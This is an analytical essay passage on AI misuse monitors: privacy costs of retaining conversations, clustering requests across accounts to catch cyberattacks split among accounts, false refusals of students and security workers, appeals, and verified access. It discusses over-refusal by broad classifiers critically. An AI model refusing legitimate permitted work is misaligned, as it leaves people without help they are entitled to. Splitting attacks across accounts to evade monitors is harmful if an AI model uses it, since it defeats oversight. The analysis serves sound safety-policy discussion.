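
### Who can read the history

Most of the conversations a company stores for linking evidence come from people who have done nothing wrong. They may include medical worries, legal problems or business secrets. Even if nobody reads them, some people will ask fewer sensitive questions once they know the company keeps their conversations and compares them with other people's.

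Anthropic's retention rules limit this intrusion. By default, its staff can't read stored conversations, and only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones. The system logs each access, and Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. A short retention period protects privacy but also removes evidence of slower campaigns.

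Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* objects that the retention rule overrides agreements that businesses had already negotiated. It adds that Anthropic alone sets the scope and sensitivity of its safeguards, with no real public governance. This is a fair criticism, because if only the company knows a monitor's error rates, outsiders can't judge whether it catches enough misuse to justify storing the data.

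Both companies have since offered businesses more privacy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for patterns across conversations. The content would stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff would learn only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, announced in September 2026, similarly lets customers store the data themselves. Automated systems send any warnings to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review them.

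Sending warnings to the customer makes sense if an employee is misusing the model or someone has stolen an employee's password. It doesn't help if the customer is behind the misuse, though that is unlikely for the large banks and other companies that helped design the system. Separate storage may also make it harder to connect activity across customers, and making those connections is the main strength of the clustering approach. OpenAI says its system is meant to detect coordination across accounts, but it had not published the technical details when it announced the preview.

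The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's new system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention. Ordinary users, who have the least power to negotiate, therefore also have the least control over who can read their conversations.

Linking may also benefit honest users. In the simulated traffic, clustering roughly halved the number of harmless conversations the monitor had to refuse in order to catch 85% of attacks. Security workers, whose questions often look doubtful, might prefer a gate that links conversations, while people who seldom ask about sensitive subjects might reasonably prefer one that keeps no history, even if it refuses every doubtful request.

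### Guilt by similarity

A gate that clusters requests across accounts may refuse someone partly because of what strangers have asked. Suppose 30 students take the same security course and each asks a chatbot for help with the same exercises. Their requests come from separate accounts, resemble one another and together cover the stages of an attack, so they look much like a cyberattack split across accounts.

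The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built could easily make this mistake. They instruct the second model to treat repetition across sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one. They also instruct it to allow educational and defensive work, while acknowledging that the test policy can block legitimate security work. Removing duplicates helps only if the students' conversations are identical.

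This kind of mistake is hard to appeal. Much of the evidence is other people's private conversations, which the company can't show to the person it refused. Even when the evidence comes from the user's own activity, the company may not explain what the user did wrong. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, a customer on OpenAI's forum complained that a warning didn't identify the activity behind it. Without knowing that, the customer couldn't correct or contest the accusation, though one complaint doesn't show that the warning was wrong or that such warnings are common.

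Companies can limit the damage by using similarity only to decide which requests need a closer look. The monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues partly follows this principle, since its decision applies only to the current request. Before closing an account, a company should require evidence from that account's own history and a review by a person. These requirements would let some organised misusers keep their accounts longer, but mistakenly refusing one request does much less harm than mistakenly banning an account.

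### People who can't verify themselves

Verified access helps some honest users who would otherwise be refused often, but it leaves others out. OpenAI says an individual applicant's eligibility for Daybreak depends partly on their subscription plan, hardware security keys, identity verification, intended use, and potential to strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity.

An established security company can meet these conditions more easily than a student, a hobbyist or an independent researcher in a country whose documents the verifier doesn't accept. An adult who appeals an age decision only has to prove their age, but an applicant for trusted access can prove who they are and still be rejected, because the company granting access also judges whether their work is worthwhile. Businesses also can't extend their own access to customers.

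Universities, employers or professional bodies could vouch for people who lack the usual documents. That would spread the work of checking applicants, but it would also give evaders more organisations to deceive and wouldn't help people who work alone.

A more accurate gate reduces the number of people who need special access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier to avoid delaying the model by weeks or months, then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses. Biology students no longer need approval for the uses that the new rules allow.
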